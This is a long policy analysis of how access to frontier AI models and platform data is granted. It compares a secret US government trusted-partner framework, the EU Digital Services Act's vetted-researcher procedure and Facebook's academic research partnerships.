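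On July 17, 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were dictating which companies and other organizations could use the newest models. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval under a program called Gold Eagle.

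A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases and that all its dealings with them are voluntary. Quartz (2026) quotes the official as saying that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". CNBC's two sources are anonymous, so their account alone would not settle the matter. But Lutnick's annex shows that the government did choose recipients in June, and Altman's memo shows that he believed the government was choosing OpenAI's recipients. In late 2026, Anthropic's help pages still provided for joint review with the government at the highest tier. The official's statement may be correct as a matter of law, but whether it is correct in practice would become clear only if a developer ignored a government request.

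### The unpublished framework and the list

The administration says it finalized the framework on August 1. According to people briefed at the White House, it covers closed models, whose weights are not released, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks (Axios, *Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and it excludes open models. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that large companies have read the rules, while the White House mostly left open-source developers out of the preview.

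The text was still secret when CBS News reported on it on September 10. It was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

Much less is known about the list of trusted partners than about Anthropic's or OpenAI's programs. The executive order calls for the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to design the framework in consultation with several other offices, but it does not specify who keeps the list. In June, Commerce issued the list for Mythos 5, while two White House offices dealt with OpenAI. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described widespread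 confusion about the program and called membership "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

The order sets out no application process, required evidence or deadline for a decision. It provides only for developers and the government to choose partners together. An organization that wants a place presumably has to persuade a developer to propose it or an official to favor it. That would be easier for the companies that spent the spring lobbying for Mythos than for a newspaper investigating a developer or the government.

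The developers have criticized this arrangement, mostly for its unpredictability. OpenAI complained that the arrangement keeps the best tools from users and businesses. Anthropic asked for a transparent process, written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers, so that defenders know whether they will have access. Some of Trump's allies objected to any restriction on access. David Sacks, formerly the president's adviser on AI, warned that restricting access could undercut the strategy for winning the AI race with China and others, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

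In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). On September 1 the group sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the two White House offices that had approached OpenAI, and asked for a preliminary injunction, an early court order that would apply while the case continued. The suit seeks disclosure and does not challenge anyone's exclusion. If Protect Democracy wins, a rejected organization may have criteria to cite, but it will still have no right to a place on the list.

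### The case for state vetting

A government can know things about an applicant that no company can find out. Semafor reported that US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic can check a firm's registration and security certificates, but it has no intelligence service to tell it who influences the firm's managers. If the officials were right, they caught a wrongful approval that Anthropic would probably have missed. They did not publish their evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were right or whether this was a wrongful refusal.

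Governments also have the advantage of legal authority. An applicant rejected by one developer can try a competitor, but a government can apply the same rule to every developer in its territory and prosecute impostors. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a fair and transparent process set by statute. The voluntary framework lacks this authority, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the framework will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

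Elected officials also have a better claim than a company's managers to decide who may hold a tool that could disable a power grid, because voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. But Congress has passed no law giving the president this role, and voters cannot see the list, so they can hardly judge it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration, concedes that the June action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

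The weakest argument for government selection is that the government has no commercial stake. Officials do not earn commissions on AI subscriptions and can in principle refuse a developer's best customer, but the government is itself a large customer, and its reported objection in April was about protecting its own supply. RUSI adds that Trump and other officials have looked favorably on the government taking shares in AI companies, as it did with the chipmaker Intel. As a part-owner, the government would share the developer's interest in admitting good customers and keeping critics out.

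### The case against, and RUSI's argument about security

Louise Marie Hurel, who wrote RUSI's June commentary, is more troubled by how the government makes decisions than by its interest in dangerous models. She uses the term "securitisation" to describe leaders presenting an issue as a threat so urgent that a small circle may settle it outside ordinary politics, with less debate and disclosure. She argues that when governments treat AI access this way, rules fragment because each developer and each government makes its own, and whole countries are shut out. In her view, companies also become easier for governments to capture because each negotiates alone.

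Hurel contrasts the executive order with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to models, but under published law. She proposes that governments and developers agree on public criteria for triggering a review and for earning the label of trusted partner. She also asks whether 30 days is the minimum a security review needs or just the period the parties could agree on. She acknowledges that standards take years to write, so she would start with minimum disclosures and leave formal standards for later. RUSI has a professional interest in the proposal because it runs a task force that develops such standards, but the events after June support her point about companies negotiating alone. Anthropic and OpenAI each had to reach an understanding with different officials in the same two weeks.

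Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its tests, a hostile government would learn which abilities Americans fear most, and a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold. Those reasons do not justify keeping the conditions for becoming a partner secret. Anthropic publishes the evidence it expects from penetration testers, and doing so gives an attacker little help in forging that evidence.

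Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that developers have little ability to dispute a model's classification, because the record is classified and the order sets no standard. A would-be recipient is worse off, since it may never learn that it was considered. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the June approvals were "almost vibes-based", as quoted by PYMNTS. Khan comes from the other party, but a future administration of either party could address the complaint that the government had not hired the necessary experts.

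Unpublished rules favor incumbents, as Stigler would have predicted, because companies that have read them can prepare. A trusted partner may also gain months of experience with a model before its competitors can try it. A newsroom that applied would have to tell the government what it was investigating. If the story is about a ministry, that is no better than telling the developer.

### Who has lost access, and who fears losing it

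On June 12 an order cut off access for every foreign national, and everyone else lost access as a side effect, including any court, university or newspaper that had been using Fable 5. From June 26 to June 30, organizations outside Lutnick's annex could not use Mythos 5, even if Anthropic had already vetted them. European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Hurel expects such episodes to push other countries toward open models, many of them Chinese, that the United States does not control.

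The case closest to an accountability institution involves the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests developers' models. In September the White House wanted a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them. The reason, as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), was "because they're American companies". The request was for a delay, not a permanent refusal, but it would let one government decide when another could check a company's safety claims. The quoted reason is about the companies' nationality, not the institute's competence or security.

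So far, the exclusion of domestic critics is only a fear. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. The think tank says this case is hypothetical, and it would surely have cited a real one if it had known of any. Conner wrote both this analysis and the October article on the framework's open questions, so they are not independent warnings. Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk gives the fear some basis, but if that was retaliation, it was against a developer rather than an applicant.

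None of these accounts mentions a newsroom, court, legislature, research group or civil-society organization that applied to become a trusted partner and was turned down. This is weak evidence that the selection was fair, because neither Semafor nor Axios printed the names in Lutnick's annex, the government has released no figures on refusals, and these organizations may never have applied, since the program has no application form. An organization that officials quietly removed from a developer's list would also have no refusal letter to show a reporter or a judge.

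## Selection by a regulator under published law: Article 40 of the EU Digital Services Act

In the European Union, national regulators use published rules to decide which researchers may see the internal data of the largest online platforms. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, requires the platforms to give the requested data to researchers the regulators approve, whom the law calls "vetted researchers". Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, which grants this status.

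The rule covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Most are social networks and online shops, and they must provide data, not a less restricted product. Article 40 is therefore an imperfect model for deciding who may use a powerful AI system. But unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs and the White House list, it puts an independent intermediary between the applicant and the company. It also now covers a chatbot, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, as it announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

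### One application from start to finish

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first applications. Their team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study TikTok's part in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They suspected that paid influencers and live streams had unfairly amplified some candidates. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tools did not reliably supply, and for non-public material such as user-reported posts and the company's internal moderation guidelines.

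An applicant submits a dossier through an online portal run by the Commission. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, a set of answers from the Irish media regulator, lists the seven conditions of Article 40(8). Applicants must show that they:

1. belong to a research organization, as EU copyright law defines it;
2. are independent of commercial interests;
3. have disclosed who funds the research;
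4. can keep the data secure and confidential, can protect personal data, and have described how;
5. need the data, for the period requested, and are asking for no more than the research justifies;
6. will study systemic risks in the EU and the platform's measures against them;
7. will publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), adopted on July 1, 2025 and known as the delegated act, sets out the evidence an application needs. An employment contract can prove affiliation, and a signed declaration can support a claim of independence. Funding details include the source, amount and duration. The dossier must also describe the data, the planned research and the risks of handling the data, and include a short summary for later publication. According to the Irish regulator, applicants must be independent of commercial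 interests, and disclosing such an interest does not satisfy that requirement.

A researcher can apply to the coordinator in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base. The researcher's local coordinator makes a first assessment and forwards the file, but the coordinator in the platform's country always decides. The Dutch team applied in the Netherlands and expected Dutch administrative law to govern the process. They learned that the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion, and that Coimisiún na Meán would decide under Irish law because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland.

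The deciding coordinator has 80 working days to either send the platform a formal demand, called a reasoned request, or tell the researcher why it will not. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date. The Dutch team applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and heard from the Irish regulator on February 19, 2026.

The regulator rejected the application for failing five of the seven conditions. It found that the team had not proved its status, its independence from commercial interests or its ability to protect the data. It also found that the team had not adequately justified the data and time frames or explained what it would publish and how that fitted with data protection.

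Some of the objections concerned paperwork. Goanta and Iamnitchi both work full time at universities, so affiliation should have been easy to prove, but their team had sent documents in a language that the Irish authority does not use officially. The objections about security and scope were more substantial. Goanta and Iamnitchi admit that they applied too soon, before the regulators had published much of their guidance, and they do not accuse the Irish regulator of bias. They misjudged the procedure badly even though they had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on it, so a small NGO without a legal department is likely to do worse.

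Still, the team received reasons for its rejection, which Anthropic doesn't promise its rejected applicants. It could publish what went wrong, so other applicants can learn from it and outsiders can argue about whether the regulator was too strict. The team may apply again, and the decision is an administrative act that a court can review.

Had the regulator approved the application, it would have sent TikTok a reasoned request with a start date, an end date and a method of access. The company might transfer the files, or let the researchers work in a secure processing environment, a controlled system from which they cannot take the data away. The coordinator also publishes an overview of each request on the portal. The remaining steps have their own time limits:

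| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision, including any first assessment at home | Coordinator in the platform's country | 80 working days from the application, longer with reasons |
| Asking for an amendment | Platform | 15 days from the reasoned request |
| Ruling on the amendment | Coordinator in the platform's country | 15 days |
| Asking for mediation | Platform | 5 working days from the ruling |
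| Agreeing on a mediator and starting | Coordinator and platform | 20 working days from the request for mediation |
| Mediation | Coordinator, platform and anyone the coordinator invites | At most 40 working days |
| Reporting that access has begun or ended | Platform | 3 working days |

If every step through the end of mediation takes the maximum time and the coordinator needs no extension, the process lasts nearly eight months. That may be acceptable for a three-year research project, but it is too slow to be useful to a newsroom during an election campaign.

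Along with the data, the platform must supply whatever the researchers need to understand it, such as codebooks and records of changes. It may not restrict the use of standard analytical tools or impose its own deletion rules unless the reasoned request specifies this. Access ends on the stated date, and a researcher who needs longer must apply again. Under Article 40(10), the coordinator must end access early if an investigation shows that the researcher no longer meets the conditions, but it must first let the researcher respond.

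### The duty to supply, and the ways around it

A platform that receives a reasoned request must supply the data. Irish law repeats this obligation, stating that the company "shall provide access to data to a vetted researcher" once the regulator has issued a request (*Broadcasting Act 2009*, Law Reform Commission's updated text, 2009). If a company breaks the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and add daily penalties if it ignores the decision (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

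The company can ask the coordinator to amend a request on only two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It cannot object that the researcher is a critic or that the findings may embarrass it. Under Article 40(6), it must also propose another way of providing the data, or other data that would serve the purpose. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations may justify changing the means of access, for example by requiring stricter confidentiality, but should not lead to automatic refusal.

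The exception for trade secrets could still become broad. A platform can call almost any internal ranking system a trade secret, and an AI developer could say the same of nearly everything behind its product. The coordinator must therefore examine whether the company has supported its claim of vulnerability with evidence, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the chosen method of access already reduces that risk. How narrow the exception is will depend on how coordinators rule, and none is known to have ruled yet.

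Mediation gives the company another chance to object, but little power to change the coordinator's decision. The coordinator may decline to take part, and the company pays all the costs. If the talks fail, the decision stands.

The company can also go to court. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's briefing, notes that a platform may need to use the Irish appeal routes, which have tight time limits, if it thinks a researcher is entitled to no data at all. So the two grounds limit what a company can argue before the regulator, but a judge may hear a broader challenge to the researcher's status. Large companies can afford such cases much more easily than universities. It is less clear whether researchers could sue a platform for breaking the Act, because, according to Peers, the case law has not settled whether private parties can enforce it.

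### Independence from companies and ministers

Article 50 of the Act requires coordinators to act with complete independence. They may not seek or take instructions from any other public authority or any private party, so a minister cannot, for example, lawfully order them to reject a study of government propaganda. Member states must also give them enough money, staff and technical resources.

The selection criteria come from legislation and a delegated act on which the Commission consulted the public. The Commission received 133 contributions to a call for evidence in 2023 and 109 comments on a draft in late 2024. Platforms, researchers and civil-society groups took part, and the final text is public. This gives companies less room for the private bargaining that surrounded access to Mythos.

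Like any outside gatekeeper, a coordinator still depends on the platform for information. To address this problem, the Act allows for "independent advisory mechanisms". Under the delegated act, a coordinator can choose to consult outside experts before issuing a reasoned request or ruling on an amendment, but does not have to follow their opinion. The experts must declare that they have no ties to the company or the applicants and no interest in the outcome. The delegated act does not create a standing intermediary body of the kind the European Digital Media Observatory had proposed.

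It is not publicly known whether any coordinator has used this option. Coordinators must record consultations and opinions in AGORA, an internal information system for the authorities, so a consultation could happen without the public learning of it. The Dutch team does not mention experts in its account. The obvious time to consult them would be during a dispute over trade secrets, which can begin only after a coordinator has issued a reasoned request.

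### Results by late 2026

By May 19, 2026, the coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media companies, on subjects including illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to a Commission official, no researcher had yet obtained access.

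Accounts from September conflict. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported on September 4 that the NGO AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted-researcher access to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites. Twelve days later, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social-science institute that advises applicants, told a conference that the coordinators had approved no applications for non-public data, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026). Weller's account fits the May figures better, and AlgorithmWatch may have applied without yet receiving anything. However, the conference notes are secondhand, and a first approval could have gone unnoticed. On either account, the procedure had produced at most one known approval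 in almost eleven months.

Demand had looked much stronger beforehand. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) gathered 116 responses between March and May 2025, 82% of them from academic institutions and 12% from NGOs. The 103 respondents who planned to apply within a year expected to submit 602 applications, 448 of them in the first six months. After almost seven months, researchers across the whole EU had submitted 49. Some shortfall was likely, because the regulator found its respondents through research networks and called the numbers indicative. Stating an intention to apply also takes far less effort than preparing a dossier, which requires months of work by lawyers and security staff.

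Of the respondents, 58% had worried about funding, 47% about the application process and 45% about the compliance requirements. Only 39% had access to a secure processing environment, which the most sensitive data may require. A third said their organizations lacked infrastructure or legal resources. These obstacles are harder for small universities, which can't assign a lawyer and a security officer to an application as rich ones can.

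The survey also shows why researchers wanted a regulator to decide. Of the 27 respondents who had applied to platforms' own access programs, two received all the data they asked for, 16 received part of it and nine received none. The group is small, and some of the nine may have asked for too much. But the companies had set the requirements and judged the requests themselves, as Anthropic and OpenAI do now.

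Platforms must publish data catalogues, which researchers can use to work out what to request. Weller called these catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial. Researchers may legally request data that a catalogue omits, but they will struggle to explain why a dataset is necessary if they don't know it exists.

### Enforcement and pressure from Washington

The Commission, not the national coordinators, is ultimately responsible for making platforms comply. So far it has enforced a related rule, Article 40(12), under which researchers apply directly to the platform for publicly accessible data such as posts. It has opened several proceedings, and AliExpress, the Chinese shopping site, avoided a possible fine by making binding commitments.

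In December 2025 the Commission issued its first decision finding a breach of the Act and fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million. The decision covered researcher access, X's paid checkmarks and its advertising archive. On researcher access, the Commission objected that X's terms barred researchers from collecting public data independently and that its application process created unnecessary barriers. The fine is evidence that the Commission will punish an American company over researcher access. It is weaker evidence about access for vetted researchers, who can request internal experiments and moderation records, because a company is likely to defend those harder than public posts.

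The Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee released a document about the decision, which it called a "secret censorship ruling", although the Act requires publication, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. The release also gave researchers a detailed view of how the Commission interprets Article 40.

In December 2025 the US State Department also announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the Act; the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that reports illegal content under it; and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which publishes research critical of platforms. None was a vetted researcher, but a scholar who needs to attend American conferences or has family in the United States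 could reasonably hesitate before asking for X's internal data.

Researchers already feared repercussions before the visa bans. In the Irish survey, 43% cited possible legal, personal or safety repercussions of research on large platforms as a barrier, and 23% feared repercussions because of their topic. The survey did not separate lawsuits by companies from harassment or action by governments. Article 40 does not protect researchers against any of these, and a foreign government can affect who gets access by frightening researchers out of applying, even if it has no influence over the coordinator.

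### Who cannot become a vetted researcher

Anyone may apply, including journalists, but most newsrooms fail the first condition, which is that a vetted researcher must belong to a research organization. The Irish regulator says such organizations may include civil-society organizations that do scientific research to support their public-interest mission. An NGO with a research department may therefore qualify, but one that mainly campaigns or handles complaints probably will not. A reporter would usually need to join a university project.

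Unaffiliated researchers can still seek public data under Article 40(12) if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can protect the data and need it to study systemic risks. But the coordinator cannot request the data on their behalf, so a journalist investigating a platform has to ask that platform directly.

Even a reporter with a university partner would find the terms awkward. The platform learns the research topic from the reasoned request, and the public can read the topic on the portal. The platform cannot refuse because of the topic, but it can prepare its lawyers and press office. Vetted researchers also may not share the data with anyone outside the approved application, including reviewers. An editor or fact-checker who wanted to examine the evidence would have to be named in the application from the start, because the regulator requires a new application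 to add team members.

Those limits also affect academics. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that other scientists may be unable to check findings based on data they cannot see. Dropping the secrecy would be a poor solution, because the data may include some users' private activity. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest new forms of peer review for highly sensitive work.

The purpose of the research must be to study systemic risks in the EU, which the Act defines broadly enough to include illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, the protection of minors, and mental well-being. Researchers outside the EU can apply, and they can request data about other parts of the world if the data help explain a risk in the EU. An application to study an Indian election for its own sake would fail. So would a court expert's request for records of one litigant's conversations with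 a chatbot, unless the expert could present the case as part of a wider risk and had the backing of a research organization.

### Ireland's workload and the Commission's politics

When the Irish regulator published its survey in September 2025, it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then under the strictest rules. The 15 included all seven that respondents most wanted to study, among them TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. One national authority therefore decides most of the applications that matter to the public debate. This should make decisions more consistent, but a mistake or delay by that authority affects researchers across Europe.

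Coimisiún na Meán has a dedicated team for the task, staffed with academics, and encourages applicants to start with their home coordinators so that those coordinators share the work. But Goanta and Iamnitchi describe considerable resource limits and warn that incomplete applications waste places in a long queue. A long queue gives the regulator a reason to be strict, because refusing an application closes the file, while approving it may start a dispute with a multinational company. Nothing in the published record shows that the regulator has acted on this incentive.

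Ireland also benefits from hosting these companies, so its government has a reason to want good relations with them. The independence rule forbids the government to instruct the regulator, but ministers still influence appointments. In November 2026, after an open competition, the media minister announced that Sinéad McSweeney would become Online Safety Commissioner and a member of Coimisiún na Meán, according to Irish Legal News' *Sinéad McSweeney appointed Ireland’s Online Safety Commissioner*. McSweeney is a former Twitter executive, and Coimisiún na Meán's *Statement on the appointment of Sinéad McSweeney as Online Safety Commissioner* (2026) welcomed her experience of the public sector and "the online world".

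A regulator that hires from the companies it supervises may absorb their assumptions. But McSweeney settled a High Court action against Twitter in 2022, according to The Irish Times' *Former Twitter executive to become State’s next online safety commissioner* (2026), so she is unlikely to act on that company's behalf. Her appointment alone would fall far short of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. It is also unclear how involved she will be in vetting researchers, which the regulator's survey report places in its research and strategy unit.

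The Commission poses the larger political risk. Coordinators are forbidden to take instructions, but the Commission is the EU's executive and also negotiates trade with the United States. If a platform defied a reasoned request, the researcher would depend on the Commission to open proceedings. Officials might delay a case against an American company during a tariff dispute, even if they never told a coordinator to reject an applicant. The Commission's decision against X, made despite American hostility to the Act, is evidence against this suspicion, but it is only one case, and outsiders rarely learn about proceedings that officials chose not to open.

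The companies help pay for this supervision through an annual fee to the Commission. The law requires this fee, so a company cannot withhold it to punish an unwelcome decision, as a donor could. The fee does not cover the researchers' costs, which were the largest barrier they reported.

### What ChatGPT's designation opens

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under the Act's strictest rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). Stanciuc reported that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, but the Commission's announcement allows four months, until January 2027. In early December 2026, researchers therefore could not yet use Article 40 to compel OpenAI to share data. OpenAI reports under the Act through an Irish company, so Coimisiún na Meán will presumably decide on researchers' applications for its data too.

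The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen, who co-wrote the Mozilla-supported study of 2024, and Lemoine explain that the status of ordinary chat is uncertain, because the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and conversations do not always involve a web search. They argue that chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They had argued for designating ChatGPT three years earlier, so they are not neutral, but the Act does extend risk assessment to related systems. OpenAI could dispute this reading, which could take years to resolve.

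If OpenAI holds the data, vetted researchers could ask how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites news sources. They could also request the results of tests on new features, records of changes to its moderation systems, and data on how advertisers target users. A university team studying public security might request OpenAI's internal figures on how often safeguards stop users who ask for help with an attack. Those figures would do more to answer the newsroom's question about attack planning than any of OpenAI's security programs does, if the coordinator accepts chat as part of the service.

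Article 40 does not give anyone the right to use a model with fewer safeguards or to test one before release. The specialized models in OpenAI's Daybreak program appear to fall outside the designation, which names only ChatGPT. A researcher who asked for model weights would have to explain why studying a systemic risk required them, and OpenAI could easily object that they are trade secrets. Anthropic's Claude is not designated, so a researcher would still have to ask Anthropic for access.

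## Academic intermediaries that depended on the company: the Facebook research partnerships

Unless a law obliges a company to share its internal data, researchers can get it only if the company agrees. Academics made two such agreements with Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, one in 2018 and the other in 2020. A European group later proposed a permanent body to do similar work with many companies. Facebook was sharing data about a social network, not access to an AI model. But in the first partnership it let others choose the recipients, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI have kept for themselves. Researchers still waited twenty months for the main dataset Facebook had promised.

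### Social Science One's two groups

Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, founded Social Science One in 2018. The Cambridge Analytica scandal had just broken: an academic had sold data about Facebook users to a political consultancy, in breach of an agreement with the company. King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, describe a standoff between companies and scholars. Employees and consultants can see a company's data but need its permission to publish, while outside academics can publish freely but see very little. No company would give both freedoms to the same person, so King and Persily divided them between two groups:

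- Senior academics on a commission sign confidentiality agreements and may ask the company anything relevant. In return they give up the right to publish what they learn without its approval, and they can't apply for the grants.
- Independent researchers apply for data to answer particular questions. They publish without the company's approval but don't learn its secrets.

The commission needed the company's secrets to vet proposals. If it knew, for instance, that a proposed study touched on a confidential lawsuit, it could turn the study down before the researchers had wasted a year. Outside scholars reviewed each proposal first. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American nonprofit, ran much of this process. The commission then made the final decision.

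Eight foundations with differing politics paid for the research. They pooled their money so that none could sponsor a study alone. Under the design, they were also to pay the commission members who knew Facebook's secrets. Neither Facebook nor the foundations chose the reviewers or the researchers.

Facebook kept some influence. It and the foundations jointly appointed the first co-chairs, and it had a say in the general topic, the effect of social media on democracy and future elections. It could stop a project that would break the law, violate privacy, interfere with a lawsuit or compromise its "competitive standing". A company could stretch that last ground to cover almost any embarrassing study. King and Persily replied that no company would take part without such rights. If Facebook broke the agreement, the commission had to say so publicly, but it could not make the company comply.

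### Why approved researchers waited

King and Persily expected the first dataset to take about two months. By August 2019, more than a year after the call for proposals, the 83 approved scholars had only part of the data. Some could not complete their projects, according to a letter from the funders quoted in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019). The main dataset was supposed to show which web links people shared on Facebook and who saw them. According to an August update from Social Science One, the first version listed the links but not how many people, or what kinds of people, had seen or clicked on them.

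Facebook had not built the systems it needed to share such data safely. Its lawyers also interpreted EU privacy law and the company's settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission strictly, sometimes arguing that these prohibited sharing individual-level data even without names. In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, King and Persily disagreed with that interpretation but acknowledged that Facebook, not they, had paid a $5 billion fine. Facebook had also assigned about twenty employees and millions of dollars to the project, which suggests that it did not plan to sabotage it. Outsiders can't tell how much of the caution was sincere, but the approved researchers would have waited just as long either way.

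The funders gave Facebook until September 30, 2019. The company released another dataset that month, but the funders declined to extend their support, and the Hewlett Foundation announced that the original project would wind down by the end of the year. The SSRC paused its reviews and paid existing grantees in full, whether or not they received their data.

Foundation money had kept Facebook from buying influence over the research, but the foundations had no leverage over Facebook because it did not need their grants. When the foundations left, the researchers lost more than Facebook did. Kubzansky and Drinkwater of the Omidyar Network, one of the eight funders, wrote that next time they would look for methods that did not rely on a company's goodwill.

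In December the co-chairs and their European advisers used the commission's only sanction, public criticism. Social Science One published their statement, which called the situation "untenable" and complained of "eternal delays and barriers". Facebook delivered the full dataset in February 2020. The statement may have sped up the release, though the technical work had been under way for more than a year.

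The dataset covered 38 million links that users had publicly shared more than 100 times each. To protect privacy, Facebook withheld some values and added random noise to others, a method called differential privacy. The noise made most conclusions less certain and some questions about small groups impossible to answer. King and Persily wrote that Facebook had kept its promise to let them approve the researchers and had not asked to approve findings. Letting them choose the researchers did not prevent the delay or the loss of detail.

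### The missing half of the American data

In September 2021 Facebook admitted a serious error in the data it had given researchers. The US data left out everyone without a detectable political leaning, about half of its American users. Researchers had been using it for two years, according to *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021). Fabio Giglietto, an outside scholar at the University of Urbino, found the error, The Independent reported. He had also signed a December 2019 statement that asked for independent auditors to check platforms' data, because all findings otherwise rested on trust, but nobody had appointed any.

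At least one study's findings held up fairly well after the correction. *Addendum to: Research note* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022) reports that restoring the missing users lowered the estimated share of clicks going to fake news in the December 2018 data from 10% to 7%. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is good evidence that nobody introduced it to protect the company.

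Even the corrected data were misleading, because they left out links with fewer than 100 public shares. People share fake news publicly more often than other links they see, so this omission exaggerated the importance of fake news. In a representative panel from the measurement company Nielsen, only 2.5% of clicks on Facebook went to fake news. Allen, Mobius and colleagues could measure this distortion because they had data that Facebook did not control, but no such data exist for many questions about the platform.

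### The 2020 election study

Researchers inside the company started the second partnership, which studied how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US presidential election. King and Persily recommended Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University to lead the outside team, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker recruited the rest of the 17-member team from scholars connected with Social Science One. Unlike Social Science One, the project did not hold an open competition for its data.

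Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, observed the whole project as its independent rapporteur. He told Hendrix (2023) in an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that critics could call the team "pre-vetted by Meta". However, some of its members had criticized the company for years, so Meta had at least not limited the team to supporters.

The two sides agreed on several safeguards:

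- The teams registered their study designs before seeing the results, so that nobody could change the question to suit the answer.
- Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to the Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.
- Meta could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over analysis and wording.
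- Meta's executives were not to see results until a few weeks before publication.

Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from it. Outside scholars who work with platforms often become temporary employees, but these academics refused. This protected their reputation but left them without the raw data, which Meta gave only to employees. Instead, they checked code and watched over a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran it. An academic who wanted to search users' records for an unexpected pattern had to ask a Meta employee to do it.

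The first four papers appeared in Science and Nature in July 2023. In three of the studies, researchers changed consenting users' feeds during the campaign, for example by replacing Facebook's algorithmic feed with posts in chronological order. This greatly changed what people saw but did not measurably change their political attitudes.

### Wagner's verdict and the academics' answer

By then Wagner had watched more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In his commentary in Science, he called the studies rigorous, transparent and ethical, but concluded that the project was not a model for future collaborations. In the last lines, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, he wrote that "independence by permission is not independent at all".

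The incidents Wagner described to Hendrix are less damning than that sentence. One team wanted data on who followed whom, and Meta refused to provide it for individual users. After Science accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said that network data would have been possible, because another joint team was using a different kind. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers answered precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what else existed. The episode may have been an example of this or an ordinary misunderstanding, and Wagner did not claim to know which.

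The order of the papers may also have served Meta's interests, though there were practical reasons for it. Meta's researchers told Wagner that they expected the experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. The first headlines were then favorable to Facebook. But experiments were also the quickest to analyze and the easiest to place in a leading journal, and the academics agreed to the order.

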